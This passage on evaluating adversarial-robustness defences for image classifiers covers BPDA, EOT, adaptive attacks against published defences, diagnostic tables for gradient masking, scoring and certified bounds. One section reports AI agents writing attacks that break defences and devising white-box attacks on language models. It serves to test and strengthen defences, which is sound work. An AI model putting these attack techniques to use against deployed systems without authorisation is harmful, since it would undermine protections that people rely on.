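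BPDA works only if the replacement behaves much like the original step. Tramèr and colleagues warn against using it on arbitrary non-differentiable functions, and say the loss must already be "almost differentiable".

### Averaging over randomness

A randomised defence gives a different gradient each time the attacker computes one. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradients from many draws of the random numbers r:

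$$\hat{g}(x) = \frac{\nabla_x f(x, r_1) + \nabla_x f(x, r_2) + \dots + \nabla_x f(x, r_n)}{n}$$

Here f(x, r) is the defence's output for the image x when its random draw is r. The gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients, so averaging the gradients over several draws of r estimates how the defence's average output changes with the image.

Suppose the gradient for one pixel value is +5 in 60% of draws and −5 in 40%. The average is +1, so the attack should raise the value. With one draw per step, the attack moves the value in the right direction only 60% of the time. Averaging 25 draws per step increases this to about 85%, and averaging 101 increases it to about 98%.

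When a defence averages over random choices, the attack has to include that averaging in its gradient computation. Mixup Inference, for example, blends the input with randomly chosen images and averages the network's outputs over the blends. Its designers' adaptive attack ran PGD several times and averaged the finished perturbations, which left about 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Averaging the results of several failed attacks rarely produces a successful one. Tramèr and colleagues instead computed the gradient through the whole blending process, with newly chosen images at every step. This left 43.9% accuracy, almost the same as the 42.5% for the network without Mixup Inference.

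Some defences need both techniques. ME-Net deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image, and the reconstruction has no useful gradient. BPDA alone left 35% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while BPDA with gradients averaged over 40 random deletions left 15%. Tramèr and colleagues couldn't see why the attack didn't lower accuracy further, so they removed the deletion and reconstruction and attacked the classifier alone. They could not get its accuracy below 10%. Training on the reconstructed images had apparently made the classifier slightly robust by itself, so 15% was probably close to the best an attack on the whole defence could do.

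### The ICLR 2018 defences

Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were presented as robust to white-box attackers, without proof. Seven relied on what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients, which is gradient masking caused by a defence's design. The table shows how the attacks got past each of the seven.

| Defence | Obstacle | Attack | Accuracy left (%) |
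|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (CIFAR-10) | Steps with no gradient | BPDA | 0 |
| Input transformations (ImageNet) | Steps with no gradient, some also random | BPDA and EOT | 0 |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality, a detector (CIFAR-10) | Unusable gradients | High-confidence adversarial examples | 5 |
| Stochastic activation pruning (CIFAR-10) | Randomness inside the network | EOT with 10 draws | 0 |
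| Random resizing and padding (ImageNet) | Randomness before the network | EOT | 0 |
| PixelDefend (CIFAR-10) | A long generative process | BPDA | 9 |
| Defense-GAN (MNIST) | An optimisation loop | BPDA | 55 |

Athalye and colleagues count the first six as completely broken and Defense-GAN as partly broken. Their result for PixelDefend is close to the 10% that Uesato and colleagues reached with SPSA, a gradient-free attack. The two methods would probably fail for different reasons, so the agreement makes both figures more believable.

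A weak attack can also spoil a defence's training, as happened with thermometer encoding. This defence replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The designers built an attack for these codes and trained a network on the adversarial examples it produced. The network kept 80% accuracy against that attack at a budget of 0.031, but BPDA reduced its accuracy to 30%, well below what Athalye and colleagues measured for adversarial training without the encoding. Training against the weak attack had not prepared the network for a stronger one. The designers' own tests included a sign that this attack was weak, since adversarial examples transferred from another network left 67% accuracy, less than the 80% under their white-box attack.

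The paper that introduced random resizing and padding dismissed averaging over many more random patterns as "computationally impossible". Its strongest attack used a small fixed set of patterns and left the model with 32.8% accuracy. EOT, which averages over randomly sampled patterns, reduced accuracy to 0%, even when Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the model was wrong all ten times.

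For defences with an optimisation loop, Athalye and colleagues proposed a third technique, called reparameterisation. Defense-GAN uses such a loop to replace each image with the closest image that a generator network can produce. The attacker can write the image as x = h(z), choosing h so that the loop g leaves its output unchanged:

$$g(h(z)) = h(z)$$

The attack then searches over z, and its gradient does not have to pass through the loop. Athalye and colleagues used this to find adversarial examples among the generator's own images. These would defeat a perfect version of Defense-GAN, but the real loop is imperfect and altered them too. They therefore used BPDA instead, which succeeded only 45% of the time. The remaining 55% accuracy may be due more to the loop's errors than to the idea behind the defence.

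The other two of the nine defences were adversarial training and a variant of it, and no attack lowered their accuracy below what their designers had claimed.

### Thirteen defences that seemed well tested

Designers responded to results like these by using adaptive attacks. According to Tramèr and colleagues, hardly any defence papers used them in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. The same researchers attacked thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences, chosen to represent different ideas, and lowered the accuracy of every one well below what its designers had claimed. Designers confirmed the results for twelve of the thirteen.

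Tramèr and colleagues report that three of the thirteen defences had no real adaptive evaluation. Most of the others had one, but it often reused an adaptive attack from work on an earlier defence. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques to do better. The original evaluations had missed, for example, that a few lines of code ruined the gradient in one case and that the attack had the wrong objective in another.

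#### Error-correcting codes

This 2019 defence replaces one classifier with many small ones. Each answers a yes-or-no question about the image, and the correct answers for a class form its codeword. With three classifiers, "cat" might be 101 and "dog" 010. If the classifiers return 0.9, 0.2 and 0.7, the closest codeword is 101, so the defence predicts "cat". An attacker should therefore have to cause errors in several classifiers at once.

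The designers reported 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031 and nearly 40% at a budget of 0.5. The second figure cannot reflect real robustness, because an attacker with a budget of 0.5 can turn every image the same grey. The designers took the drop in accuracy at larger budgets as evidence that the defence did not mask gradients.

Tramèr and colleagues found the fault in the code. Each classifier's output passed through a sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, then through a logarithm, and then into the formula that turns logits into probabilities. The cross-entropy loss took another logarithm. This chain causes no problems in exact arithmetic, but rounding makes it very unstable and can reduce the gradient to exactly zero.

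They removed the sigmoid and the first logarithm and switched to the CW loss, which brought accuracy below 20%. They then targeted each of the nine wrong classes, tried five random starts for each, and kept any image that worked at any step. This brought accuracy below 5%. An evaluator may simplify a defence in this way to find candidate images, but should count a candidate only if it also fools the unmodified defence.

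#### The Odds are Odd

*The Odds are Odd* (Roth and colleagues, 2019) describes a detector based on the idea that adversarial examples are more sensitive to noise than ordinary images. Let $m_i(x)$ be the predicted class's lead over class i, measured in logits. The detector adds random noise δ many times and measures how much of the lead disappears on average:

$$T_i(x) = m_i(x) - \mathbb{E}_{\delta}\left[m_i(x+\delta)\right]$$

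It rejects the image if this loss of lead is above a threshold for any class.

Suppose the threshold is 3. An ordinary image might have a lead of 8 that noise reduces to 7, so T is 1 and the detector accepts it. PGD keeps raising the wrong class's lead, perhaps to 30, and if noise cuts this to 12, T is 18. A minimum-distance attack stops just past the decision boundary, where the wrong class's lead is perhaps 0.1. If noise restores the original class and changes that lead to −4, T is 4.1. The detector rejects both adversarial images, the first because its lead is too large and the second because its lead is too small.

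The designers had tried PGD with EOT, the standard attack on a randomised defence. This attack made the wrong label withstand noise better but still pushed that label's lead abnormally high. They reported that the detector caught 71.4% of adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

Tramèr and colleagues gave the attack a different aim. They took an ordinary image $x_t$ from another class and used PGD to make the altered image x′ produce the same logits z, by minimising

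$$\lVert z(x') - z(x_t) \rVert_2^2$$

If an image has ordinary logits, its lead is also ordinary. The attack always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of the images, or 10% in a version that uses ten kinds of noise. Averaging this new objective over noise as well reduced the detection rate to zero, although the detector still rejected some clean images by mistake.

They note that the same detector might be harder to evade this way if it protected an adversarially trained network, because other research has found it hard to match another image's logits on such a network.

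### A loss whose maximum is a real error

The last case shows why the loss deserves as much attention as the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues recommend a "consistent" loss, for which a higher value always means a stronger attack. Their test is whether the defence could still correctly handle an image that maximises the loss. If it could, the loss is inconsistent, and more steps or better gradients won't fix it.

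They found this flaw even in a defence whose evaluation they admired. The defence trains one detector for each class on adversarial examples, predicts the class whose detector gives the highest score, and rejects the image if that score is too low. The designers' attack raised the highest score among the detectors for the wrong classes. But if the correct detector's score is 5 and the best wrong one is 3, a change to the image that raises both by 10 increases the attack's loss from 3 to 13 without changing the prediction.

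Tramèr and colleagues replaced this with a separate attack for each wrong class. Each attack raised the target class's score relative to the highest other score until the target scored highest, then kept raising it to avoid rejection. With the threshold set to reject 5% of clean images, accuracy fell from 55% to 37%. They stopped there because the defence was simple, they saw no signs of gradient masking, and doubling the steps to 200 and adding ten restarts lowered accuracy by only about one more percentage point.

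A loss can also fail because it has too many parts. Another of the thirteen defences rejects an image if noise changes the prediction too much, or if gradient descent needs too many steps to change the label. The designers attacked it with a sum of four loss terms, two of them using BPDA. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that one term was drowning out the rest. They made a high-confidence adversarial image x′ with ordinary PGD and then searched along the straight line between it and the original x:

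$$x_\alpha = \alpha x' + (1-\alpha)\,x$$

At α = 1 the image is far from the decision boundary and fails the second test, but if α is too small, the image is too close to the boundary and fails the first. A binary search usually found an α in between at which the image passed both tests, and the attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% without the defence detecting any of the images.

### The dummy-class defence

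The dummy-class defence that Yu and colleagues broke in 2026 is a clear recent example of how an attack can optimise the wrong objective. The defence gives each of its K classes a second, dummy output. When the network is in use, it counts the dummy output as the real class, so an attack that pushes a cat image into "dummy cat" still leaves it classified as a cat.

Standard attacks aim for

$$z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i < 0$$

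where $z_y$ is the logit of the correct class. If the dummy output for that class has index y + K, the defence makes a mistake only when

$$\max(z_y, z_{y+K}) - \max_{i \notin \{y,\, y+K\}} z_i < 0$$

Suppose the logits for "cat", "dummy cat" and "dog" start at 4, 3 and 2, with all the others lower, and an attack changes them to 1, 5 and 2. The "cat" logit minus the largest other logit is now 1 − 5 = −4, which a standard attack counts as a success. But the defence treats "dummy cat" as "cat", so the margin over "dog" is 5 − 2 = 3 and the defence still outputs "cat". An attack that stops at its first apparent success will return this harmless image.

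Yu and colleagues' dummy-aware weighted attack (DAWA) lowers both outputs together. It computes the MIFPE loss once for the true class and once for its dummy, then adds them with weights α and 1 − α, where

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-c\,(z_y - z_{y+K})}}$$

The attack worked best against one of the defences when c was about 2. With that value, α in the example starts at 0.88, so the attack focuses mostly on lowering "cat". Once "cat" is at 1 and "dummy cat" is at 5, α is 0.0003, and the attack focuses almost entirely on lowering "dummy cat".

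The table shows accuracy in per cent for three CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255. Each combines dummy classes with a different form of adversarial training.

| Attack | PGD training | MART | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 88.81 | 80.65 | 89.51 |
| CW loss, 100 steps | 73.03 | 58.23 | 74.90 |
| PGD, 100 steps | 62.71 | 57.81 | 63.80 |
| AutoAttack | 58.61 | 50.18 | 57.18 |
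| DAWA, 100 steps | 32.01 | 40.65 | 34.04 |
| DAWA with targets, 1,000 steps | 29.52 | 39.83 | 31.32 |

A chart in the same paper gives somewhat different figures for the first network: 56.80% under AutoAttack, and 35.60% and 26.42% under the two versions of DAWA. In both sets of figures, AutoAttack's is about twice as high as it should be. DAWA beat AutoAttack's result on this network after three steps, so extra computation doesn't explain the difference.

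AutoAttack failed even though its attacks use different kinds of access. Three follow gradients and Square uses only the outputs, but all four compare "cat" with the highest other output, so even Square will keep a change that raises "dummy cat". A varied set of attacks protects against faults in the gradients, but not against a fault in the objective that all the attacks share.

AutoAttack has no hard-label attack. Running one on the complete defence would avoid this mistake, because it uses only the final answer, after the defence has turned "dummy cat" back into "cat". A simpler fix for the other attacks might be to merge each pair of outputs by keeping the higher logit. Yu and colleagues argue that attacking the merged output is not enough, and they found that a sharp switch between the two outputs worked less well than smooth weights. But merging would at least make each attack's success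 criterion match the defence's actual errors, and an evaluator should check for this match in any defence that processes the network's output.

### Purification defences

Diffusion purification adds noise to an image, then uses a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, to remove both the noise and any adversarial perturbation. This process combines the main obstacles to a gradient attack because it is long and random at every stage.

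Early evaluations of these defences gave encouraging results, but *Auto-ART* summarises two later studies that contradict them. Kassis and colleagues (2025) found that the earlier tests had used faulty gradients through the diffusion process and had purified each image only once. With correct gradients and proper sampling of the randomness, robustness collapsed, even for versions that purify an image several times and take a majority vote. Xiao and colleagues confirmed this independently with the DiffHammer framework. BPDA had been good enough against PixelDefend, but here the approximate gradients made the defence look stronger than it was. An evaluator who can compute the exact gradient, even if it takes a lot of computation, should do so for at least some images before trusting an approximation.

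The same problem affects defences that need much less computation. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested ways of cleaning the images that AI agents see when they use websites such as online shops. When the attacker didn't know the defence, accuracy was 40.0% with JPEG compression and 39.6% with added noise. The adaptive attack made two perturbations for each page, one of them restricted to gradual changes across the image, and the evaluation counted the worse result. Accuracy fell to 8.3% with JPEG compression and 12.1% with added noise. The test used only 60 pages, so the 95% interval for the JPEG figure runs from about 2% to 17%, still far below 40%.

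### Whether adaptation can be automated

All this takes skilled work, and Tramèr and colleagues argued that no automated tool could replace it. Their reason is an informal "no-free-lunch" rule: for any attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust. When they compared their results with AutoAttack's on the four defences that both had tested, AutoAttack had only partly succeeded against two that they had broken completely. AutoAttack also can't run directly on defences that reject inputs.

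Automated search can make an attack tool less rigid by finding a better combination of attacks, or better settings, for each defence. Yu and colleagues describe Composite Adversarial Attacks, published by Mao and colleagues in 2021, as automatically selecting an effective sequence of attacks. But such a search scores each combination by the success rule it was given. Yu and colleagues point out that most automated tools share the objective that dummy classes exploit, and searching among attacks with that objective would not correct it.

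AI agents are a stronger challenge to the argument, because an agent can read a defence's code and write a new attack for it. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 51 implementations of published defences. Carlini and Tramèr were two of the four researchers who had written that adaptation cannot be automated. The agent received the code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and had to return altered images. A defence counted as broken if its accuracy on the altered images was less than half its accuracy on clean images.

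The best agent in the version from March 2025, based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke 11 of the 51 defences, or 21%. It worked in four stages, and the researchers recorded how many defences it got through each one:

| Stage | Defences completed (of 51) |
|---|---|
| Run the defence correctly on an image | 31 |
| Make the defence differentiable | 22 |
| Carry out a successful one-step attack | 13 |
| Carry out a successful many-step attack | 11 |

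The models failed most often at the first stage, before they had to design an attack. None of them broke any of the 16 defences written in an old version of the TensorFlow library, because they kept calling functions that this version doesn't have. The later failures had more to do with adaptation. In one case, the agent made a defence "differentiable" by inventing a gradient that was the sum of the pixels, which is useless for an attack. The agent never found the right fix for defences that obfuscated their gradients.

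Messy research code was a large part of the difficulty. An agent based on the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of 24 defences rewritten as clear teaching exercises, but only 13% of the real ones.

Agents soon surpassed the 21% figure. In the version published in July 2025, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences and that a combination of agents broke 37% of them and 87% of the exercises. Those models are now well behind the best available, so 37% is probably too low for current agents. *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents have also devised white-box attacks on language models that outperform more than 30 existing methods, though the agents did much worse without a library of earlier attacks.

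The benchmark's scores are hard to read as a share of what a human expert could do. Some defences may be robust enough that no attack could halve their accuracy. The network of Mądry and colleagues, for example, fell from 87.3% to 45.8% under 20-step PGD, which is slightly more than half its original accuracy. A defence that falls from 90% to 44% also counts as broken even if a better attack would bring it to zero, so a broken defence may not have been evaluated thoroughly.

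The no-free-lunch rule still holds for any fixed attack, including one written by an agent. But it doesn't show that an agent can't write a new attack, and results since 2025 make it much harder to defend the claim that adaptation needs a person. An agent's successful attack is as good as a person's, because anyone can run the altered images through the defence and check. Its failure is weaker evidence, since the agent may not have got the code to run. In the March 2025 tests, an attempt cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, so an evaluator can afford to run several agents alongside attacks designed by hand.

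## Reading the results together

An evaluator who runs white-box, transfer, gradient-free and adaptive attacks gets a separate robust accuracy for each. An attacker needs only one attack to work on an image, so the evaluator has to combine the results image by image.

### The per-example worst case

Under this scoring rule, an image counts as robust only if every attack fails on it. Let $c_a(x_i)$ be 1 if the model still classifies image $x_i$ correctly after attack a, and 0 if it doesn't. For N images and a set A of attacks, the score is

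$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\,\min_{a \in A}\, c_a(x_i)$$

Many papers instead report the accuracy left by the best single attack:

$$\min_{a \in A}\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_a(x_i)$$

The per-example score can equal this figure or be lower, but never higher. Take ten images that a model classifies correctly before any attack:

| Attack | Images it breaks | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 60% |
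| Transfer | 1, 5 | 80% |
| Gradient-free | 2, 3, 6 | 70% |
| Any of the three | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 40% |

Reporting 60% would count the model as robust on images 5 and 6, even though the evaluator already has adversarial examples for both.

The two figures are often very close in practice, as Carlini and colleagues note, but they can differ noticeably when gradients are masked. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024), the best single attack on one CIFAR-100 network left 12.15% accuracy, while the four attacks in AutoAttack together left 10.42%. The per-example score also makes defences easier to compare, provided they share a threat model. Without that score, one defence may look better against attack X and another against attack Y, which is of little use if either attack is weak.

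One invalid "success" is enough to mark an image as broken, so a bug in any attack can make the combined score wrong. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, corrected such a bug in an earlier version of their own attack. The attack ran in several stages and measured the budget from the previous stage's output instead of the original image, which let perturbations grow to ten times the limit. One of the defence's designers found the bug. For the corrected version, Zhang and colleagues saved the final images and checked them with a separate script that loads only the original defence and data.

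When a defence is randomised, every new attack also gives the model another chance to make a random mistake. If a model classifies an altered image correctly on 95% of draws, 20 attempts have a 64% chance of producing at least one error. The evaluator should rerun the defence on each saved image with fresh random numbers, and decide in advance how often the model must be wrong for the attack to count as successful.

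### Repairing the white-box attack

Images 5 and 6 also show that the white-box attack needs repair, because it missed an adversarial example for each of them.

You can quickly narrow down the fault by computing the white-box attack's loss on the transferred version of image 5 and comparing it with the loss where the white-box attack stopped. If the transferred image has the higher loss, the search missed it, perhaps because of misleading gradients or too few steps. If it has the lower loss, the attack needs a different loss rather than a better search, because the current loss is higher on a harmless image than on an adversarial one.

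Xia, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, treat these as separate sources of error, along with a third, the budget itself, which leaves out many changes a person wouldn't notice. They found the loss problem even on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. Some failed PGD attacks raised the cross-entropy as much as successful ones, but they spread the model's confidence over several wrong classes, none of which overtook the correct one.

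After the repair, the evaluator should rerun the attack on all ten images. Whatever made it fail on images 5 and 6 may also have made it fail on some of images 7 to 10, where no other attack succeeded.

### A diagnostic table

Most of the patterns below come from Athalye and colleagues' list of typical signs of masked gradients. In each pattern, an attack does worse than a weaker one, or fails even though a successful attack must exist.

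| Pattern | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| A gradient-free attack beats the white-box attack | Masked gradients | Examine the images that only the gradient-free attack broke; approximate or average the gradient |
| A transfer attack beats the white-box attack | Masked gradients, or a loss that doesn't suit the defence | Start the white-box attack from the transferred images; compare losses as above |
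| One step beats many steps | Steps too small to cross the budget, or a search stuck at a local peak | Plot the loss at each step; vary the step size; keep the best image, not the last |
| Success does not rise with the budget | Step size not scaled to the budget, a flat loss, or a projection bug | Rescale the steps; start from images that worked at the smaller budget |
| An unlimited budget does not reach 100% success | Zero gradients, or a loss with a dead end | Count the zero gradients; change the loss; start from an image of another class |
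| Random noise finds what optimisation missed | Severe masking or a coding error | Run the same code on an undefended network, then inspect the gradients |

The first three patterns are suspicious because a white-box attacker can also run any gradient-free, transfer or one-step attack. The budget pattern follows from the definition of the budget. Every image allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255, so a larger budget can't remove an adversarial example. With no limit on the perturbation, the attacker can replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog. Random noise uses no information about the model, so an attack that follows the gradient should rarely miss an adversarial example that noise finds.

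How much an exception matters depends on its size. A gradient-free attack that breaks one extra image in 10,000 is not a concern. Attacks can also fail the unlimited-budget test on networks whose robustness figures have held up. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) ran unlimited attacks on ten images for each of six published models. Some of the attacks on each model failed, so they called all six evaluations unreliable. But one of the six was the Carmon network, where the attacks failed on three or four of the ten images, and its robust accuracy on RobustBench is still 59.53%. A failure at an unlimited budget shows that the attack is flawed, but the flaw may have little effect at 8/255.

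### Why a clean table is not enough

Athalye and colleagues warned that their signs might not cover every case of masking, but researchers began to treat the absence of all the signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) gave a counterexample in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*. It is a defence called Parametric Noise Injection, which adds random noise inside an adversarially trained network and learns how strong the noise should be. The paper that introduced this defence had reported none of the warning signs.

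Popovic and colleagues trained their own versions on 100 ImageNet classes. At a budget of 4/255, accuracy under ten-step PGD was 50.94% without the noise and 60.60% with it, an apparent gain of almost 10 points. When they averaged each gradient over 25 random draws, accuracy with the noise fell to 44.50%, so the noise had made the network less robust. The signs were probably absent because the noise weakened PGD but still left it stronger than the one-step attack.

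A results table can also show no warning signs because every attack in it has the same fault, as happened when AutoAttack was run on the dummy-class defence. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) adds that checks for gradient masking mostly give yes-or-no answers, so they don't measure how much masking there is.

Other reassuring signs can also mislead. Zhang and colleagues broke a defence that classifies several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions and combines predictions from several layers. The rule for combining the layers masked the gradients. Even so, an attack aimed at "cat" with no limit on the perturbation size produced cat-like features, which suggested that the gradients were meaningful, and AutoAttack left 61.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues replaced the rule with a plain average, built adversarial images on the altered model and tested them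 on the original. With averaged gradients, more steps and other refinements, this attack reduced accuracy to 10.9%.

### Testing the attack itself

Since the lack of warning signs proves little, an evaluator can instead plant an adversarial example and see whether the attack finds it. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, designed such a test, which works as follows for each test image:

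1. Keep every layer of the defended network except the last.
2. Make many slightly altered copies of the image well inside the budget, and one or more copies at its edge.
3. Train a new last layer to put the inner copies in one class and the edge copies in another. Each edge copy is now an adversarial example by construction.
4. Run the original attack on this new network, and run a random search with about as many tries for comparison.

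An attack passes if it succeeds on at least 95% of images and does much better than the random search. Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of 13 defences that stronger attacks have broken, and 11 failed. In one, the attack found the planted example only 4% of the time, because part of the network kept changing its internal statistics during the attack. Fixing this and raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75 increased the attack's success rate on the test to 100%, and the defence's accuracy fell from 60.15% to at most 1%. The original attack on the multi-resolution defence above succeeded on the test only 60% of the time.

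The two flawed evaluations that passed the test show what it can miss. In one, the attack tried to move each image away from the model's predicted label instead of the true label, so on some misclassified images it corrected the model's mistake. The test didn't reveal this bug because its network classifies every starting image correctly. In the other, the test was too easy, since random search succeeded more than 75% of the time. Replacing the last layer could also remove the part of a defence that interferes with the attack, such as a set of dummy outputs, so an unusual defence needs its own version of the test.

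Defenses with detectors need two versions of the test. In the ordinary version, the planted example must get past the detector. A weak attack might pass this version because the detector rarely rejects inputs in the new task, so in the second version the attack must find an example that the detector rejects. An attack that ignores the detector should fail at least one version.

Pintor and colleagues use a less demanding approach, monitoring the attack while it runs. One of their six indicators signals incomplete optimisation if the last ten steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss. Another is for "silent success", where the attack reached an adversarial image but returned a later one that fails. They suggest a fix for each indicator, but caution that a run with no warnings only rules out known failures.

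### Masking that depends on the random seed

Gradient masking can appear in a well-known training method without anyone changing the design. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that minimises

$$\mathrm{CE}(f(x), y) + \beta \max_{x'} \mathrm{KL}\left(f(x),\, f(x')\right)$$

The KL term measures how much the model's predictions differ between the clean image x and an altered image x′ within the budget. Training can reduce this term by making the model robust, or by making it hard for the training attack to find a damaging x′.

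Li and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-100 with identical settings but different random seeds. The table compares two of them, with accuracy in per cent.

| Attack | Regular network | Masked network |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 53.63 | 55.93 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 24.41 | 28.72 |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 23.93 | 19.24 |
| Auto-PGD, DLR | 21.28 | 18.85 |
| FAB | 21.67 | 19.20 |
| Square | 24.26 | 12.15 |
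| All four (AutoAttack) | 20.27 | 10.42 |

The masked network scores better on clean images and under PGD, but it is only about half as robust under AutoAttack. During training, researchers often save the version of a network that scores best against a short PGD attack, and this will tend to select masked versions.

Li and colleagues counted a run as masked if accuracy was at least 8 points higher under PGD than under Square. With β at 3 and a learning rate of 0.1, this happened in all ten runs with a batch size of 128, seven of ten with 256 and none with 512. Raising β to 6 reduced it to at most one run in ten. CIFAR-10 was much less affected. With a batch size of 256, masking appeared in one of six runs with β at 1 and in none with β at 3 or 6. The finding is a good reason to train with several seeds and run Square on each resulting network, though it doesn't discredit every network trained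 with TRADES.

### Automatic masking scores

To detect masking during training, Li and colleagues used the first-order stationary condition (FOSC). For an attack that ends at x′, with gradient entries $g_i$ there, it is

$$\mathrm{FOSC}(x') = \epsilon \sum_i |g_i| - \sum_i g_i\,(x'_i - x_i)$$

FOSC uses the final gradient to estimate how much further the loss could rise within the budget. Suppose the budget is 8, the gradient for three pixels is 0.03, −0.01 and 0.02, and the attack has changed them by +8, −8 and −8. Multiplying the budget by the sum of the gradient's absolute values gives 8 × 0.06 = 0.48. Multiplying each pixel's change by its gradient and adding the results gives 0.24 + 0.08 − 0.16 = 0.16. FOSC is the difference, 0.32. All of it comes from the third pixel, which the attack lowered even though its gradient is positive. In the masked runs, FOSC rose sharply while PGD accuracy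 barely changed.

Li and colleagues point out in an appendix that FOSC is also zero when the gradient is zero. A low value is therefore not evidence that a network like Atzmon's, where nearly every gradient entry had vanished, is robust.

*Auto-ART*, an automated testing framework from 2026, uses the name FOSC for a different measure, the average length of the gradient, and treats any value above 0.1 as a sign of masking. Vanished gradients are short, so this measure alone would miss them. The framework also measures the gap between white-box and black-box results and the gradient's sensitivity to noise, and it flags a model if at least two of the three measures exceed their thresholds.

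Its 92% detection rate is less impressive than it sounds because the developer chose the gradient threshold to reach that rate on the same 12 configurations used to measure it. The developer also says that the thresholds may need recalibrating for other data and models. In a separate test on ten leaderboard networks, the two above the threshold were the two with the lowest robust accuracy, which is not evidence that their gradients were masked.

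*Auto-ART* also computes a quick score from how well a network's internal features separate the classes. The score ranked the ten networks much as AutoAttack did (a rank correlation of 0.82) in about a thirtieth of the time. This could help an evaluator decide which models to attack first, but the score produces no adversarial examples, so it can't lower an estimate of robust accuracy.

### Accuracy at every budget

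Testing at a single budget may not show where a defence stops working. The evaluator should plot accuracy against the budget, from zero, which gives clean accuracy, up to a budget at which the attacks succeed on every image. For the running example, budgets of 0, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 on the 0–255 scale would be sensible.

An adversarial image found at 4/255 is also valid at 8/255, so the final accuracy curve should carry successes forward to larger budgets. The evaluator should first check the raw curve for each attack, because a rise in accuracy is one of the warning signs in the diagnostic table and carrying successes forward would hide it.

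In *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness*, Reddy, Pant and colleagues (2020) used such curves to test networks that sample an image unevenly, as the retina does. Their methods improved accuracy by up to about 30 points at budgets of 0.02 or less but made little difference at larger ones. Testing at only one small budget would have made the methods look more generally useful than they were. Most of the curves come from PGD with only five steps, so the true accuracies are probably lower.

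When an attack has no limit on perturbation size, its success rate should always be 100%, so the useful figure is the mean or median distance it needed. This distance can only be so large, because a big enough change turns an image into one from another class. On MNIST, the median ℓ2 distance from a digit to the most similar image with a different label is below 9, so Carlini and colleagues rule out any claim of a larger median adversarial distance.

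### Clean accuracy and rejected inputs

Clean accuracy should be reported alongside robust accuracy because a defence can lower the attack success rate by misclassifying more clean images. Suppose one model classifies 900 of 1,000 clean images correctly and an attack breaks 400 of them. The attack success rate is 44% and robust accuracy is 50%. Another model classifies 600 correctly and the attack breaks 200, so its attack success rate is lower, at 33%, but its robust accuracy is also lower, at 40%. Reddy and colleagues avoid this problem by subtracting both the original mistakes and the successful attacks from the total.

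A defense with a detector can also appear robust by rejecting nearly everything. Carlini and colleagues recommend a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the share of adversarial images caught against the share of clean images rejected as the threshold changes. Readers can then choose the threshold that suits their application. The evaluator should rerun the attack at each threshold, because an attacker who knows the threshold will craft images that score just below it. A curve drawn from one fixed set of adversarial images will usually overstate the detector's performance.

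Zimmermann and colleagues compared detectors at a threshold that rejects 5% of clean images. One detector had a reported robust accuracy of 99%, measured with an attack that ignored it. When they attacked the classifier and detector together, robust accuracy fell below 12%. A 5% rejection rate for clean images may also be too high in practice. If one input in 10,000 is an attack, the detector will reject about 500 harmless inputs for each attack.

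### Sampling error

Robust accuracy also depends on which images happen to be in the test set. For a proportion p measured on n randomly chosen images, the 95% margin of error is approximately

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 1,000 images and 50% robust accuracy, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × 0.0158, or about 3.1 percentage points either way. It would be 9.8 points with 100 images and 1.0 point with 10,000.

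Zhang and colleagues used only 100 images, so their 10.9% accuracy has a margin of about 6 points from sampling error. That hardly matters when AutoAttack had left accuracy at 61.8%, but 100 images would be too few to establish a gain of 2 points.

Testing two defences on the same images makes small differences easier to detect. Suppose model A is robust on 520 of 1,000 images and model B on 500. With separate test sets, the margin of error on the difference would be about 4.4 points, so chance could easily explain a 2-point gap. If both models are tested on the same images, and only A is robust on 60 of them and only B on 40, the margin shrinks to just under 2 points, so the gap is barely larger than chance would explain.

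### What certified bounds add

Attacks give an upper bound on robust accuracy, and certificates can give a lower bound. A certificate proves that no adversarial example exists within a stated distance of an image. If a method certifies 420 of 1,000 images and attacks break 450, true robust accuracy on those images is between 42% and 55%, and the remaining 130 are undecided. The bounds can be less than a percentage point apart, as they are for one of the MNIST networks on which Square did best.

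Certificates and attacks can also be used to check each other. If an attack finds an adversarial example for a certified image, either the attack exceeded the perturbation budget or the proof is wrong. *Auto-ART* cites a benchmark called SoundnessBench that revealed bugs in three established verifiers, so the proof can't be assumed correct.

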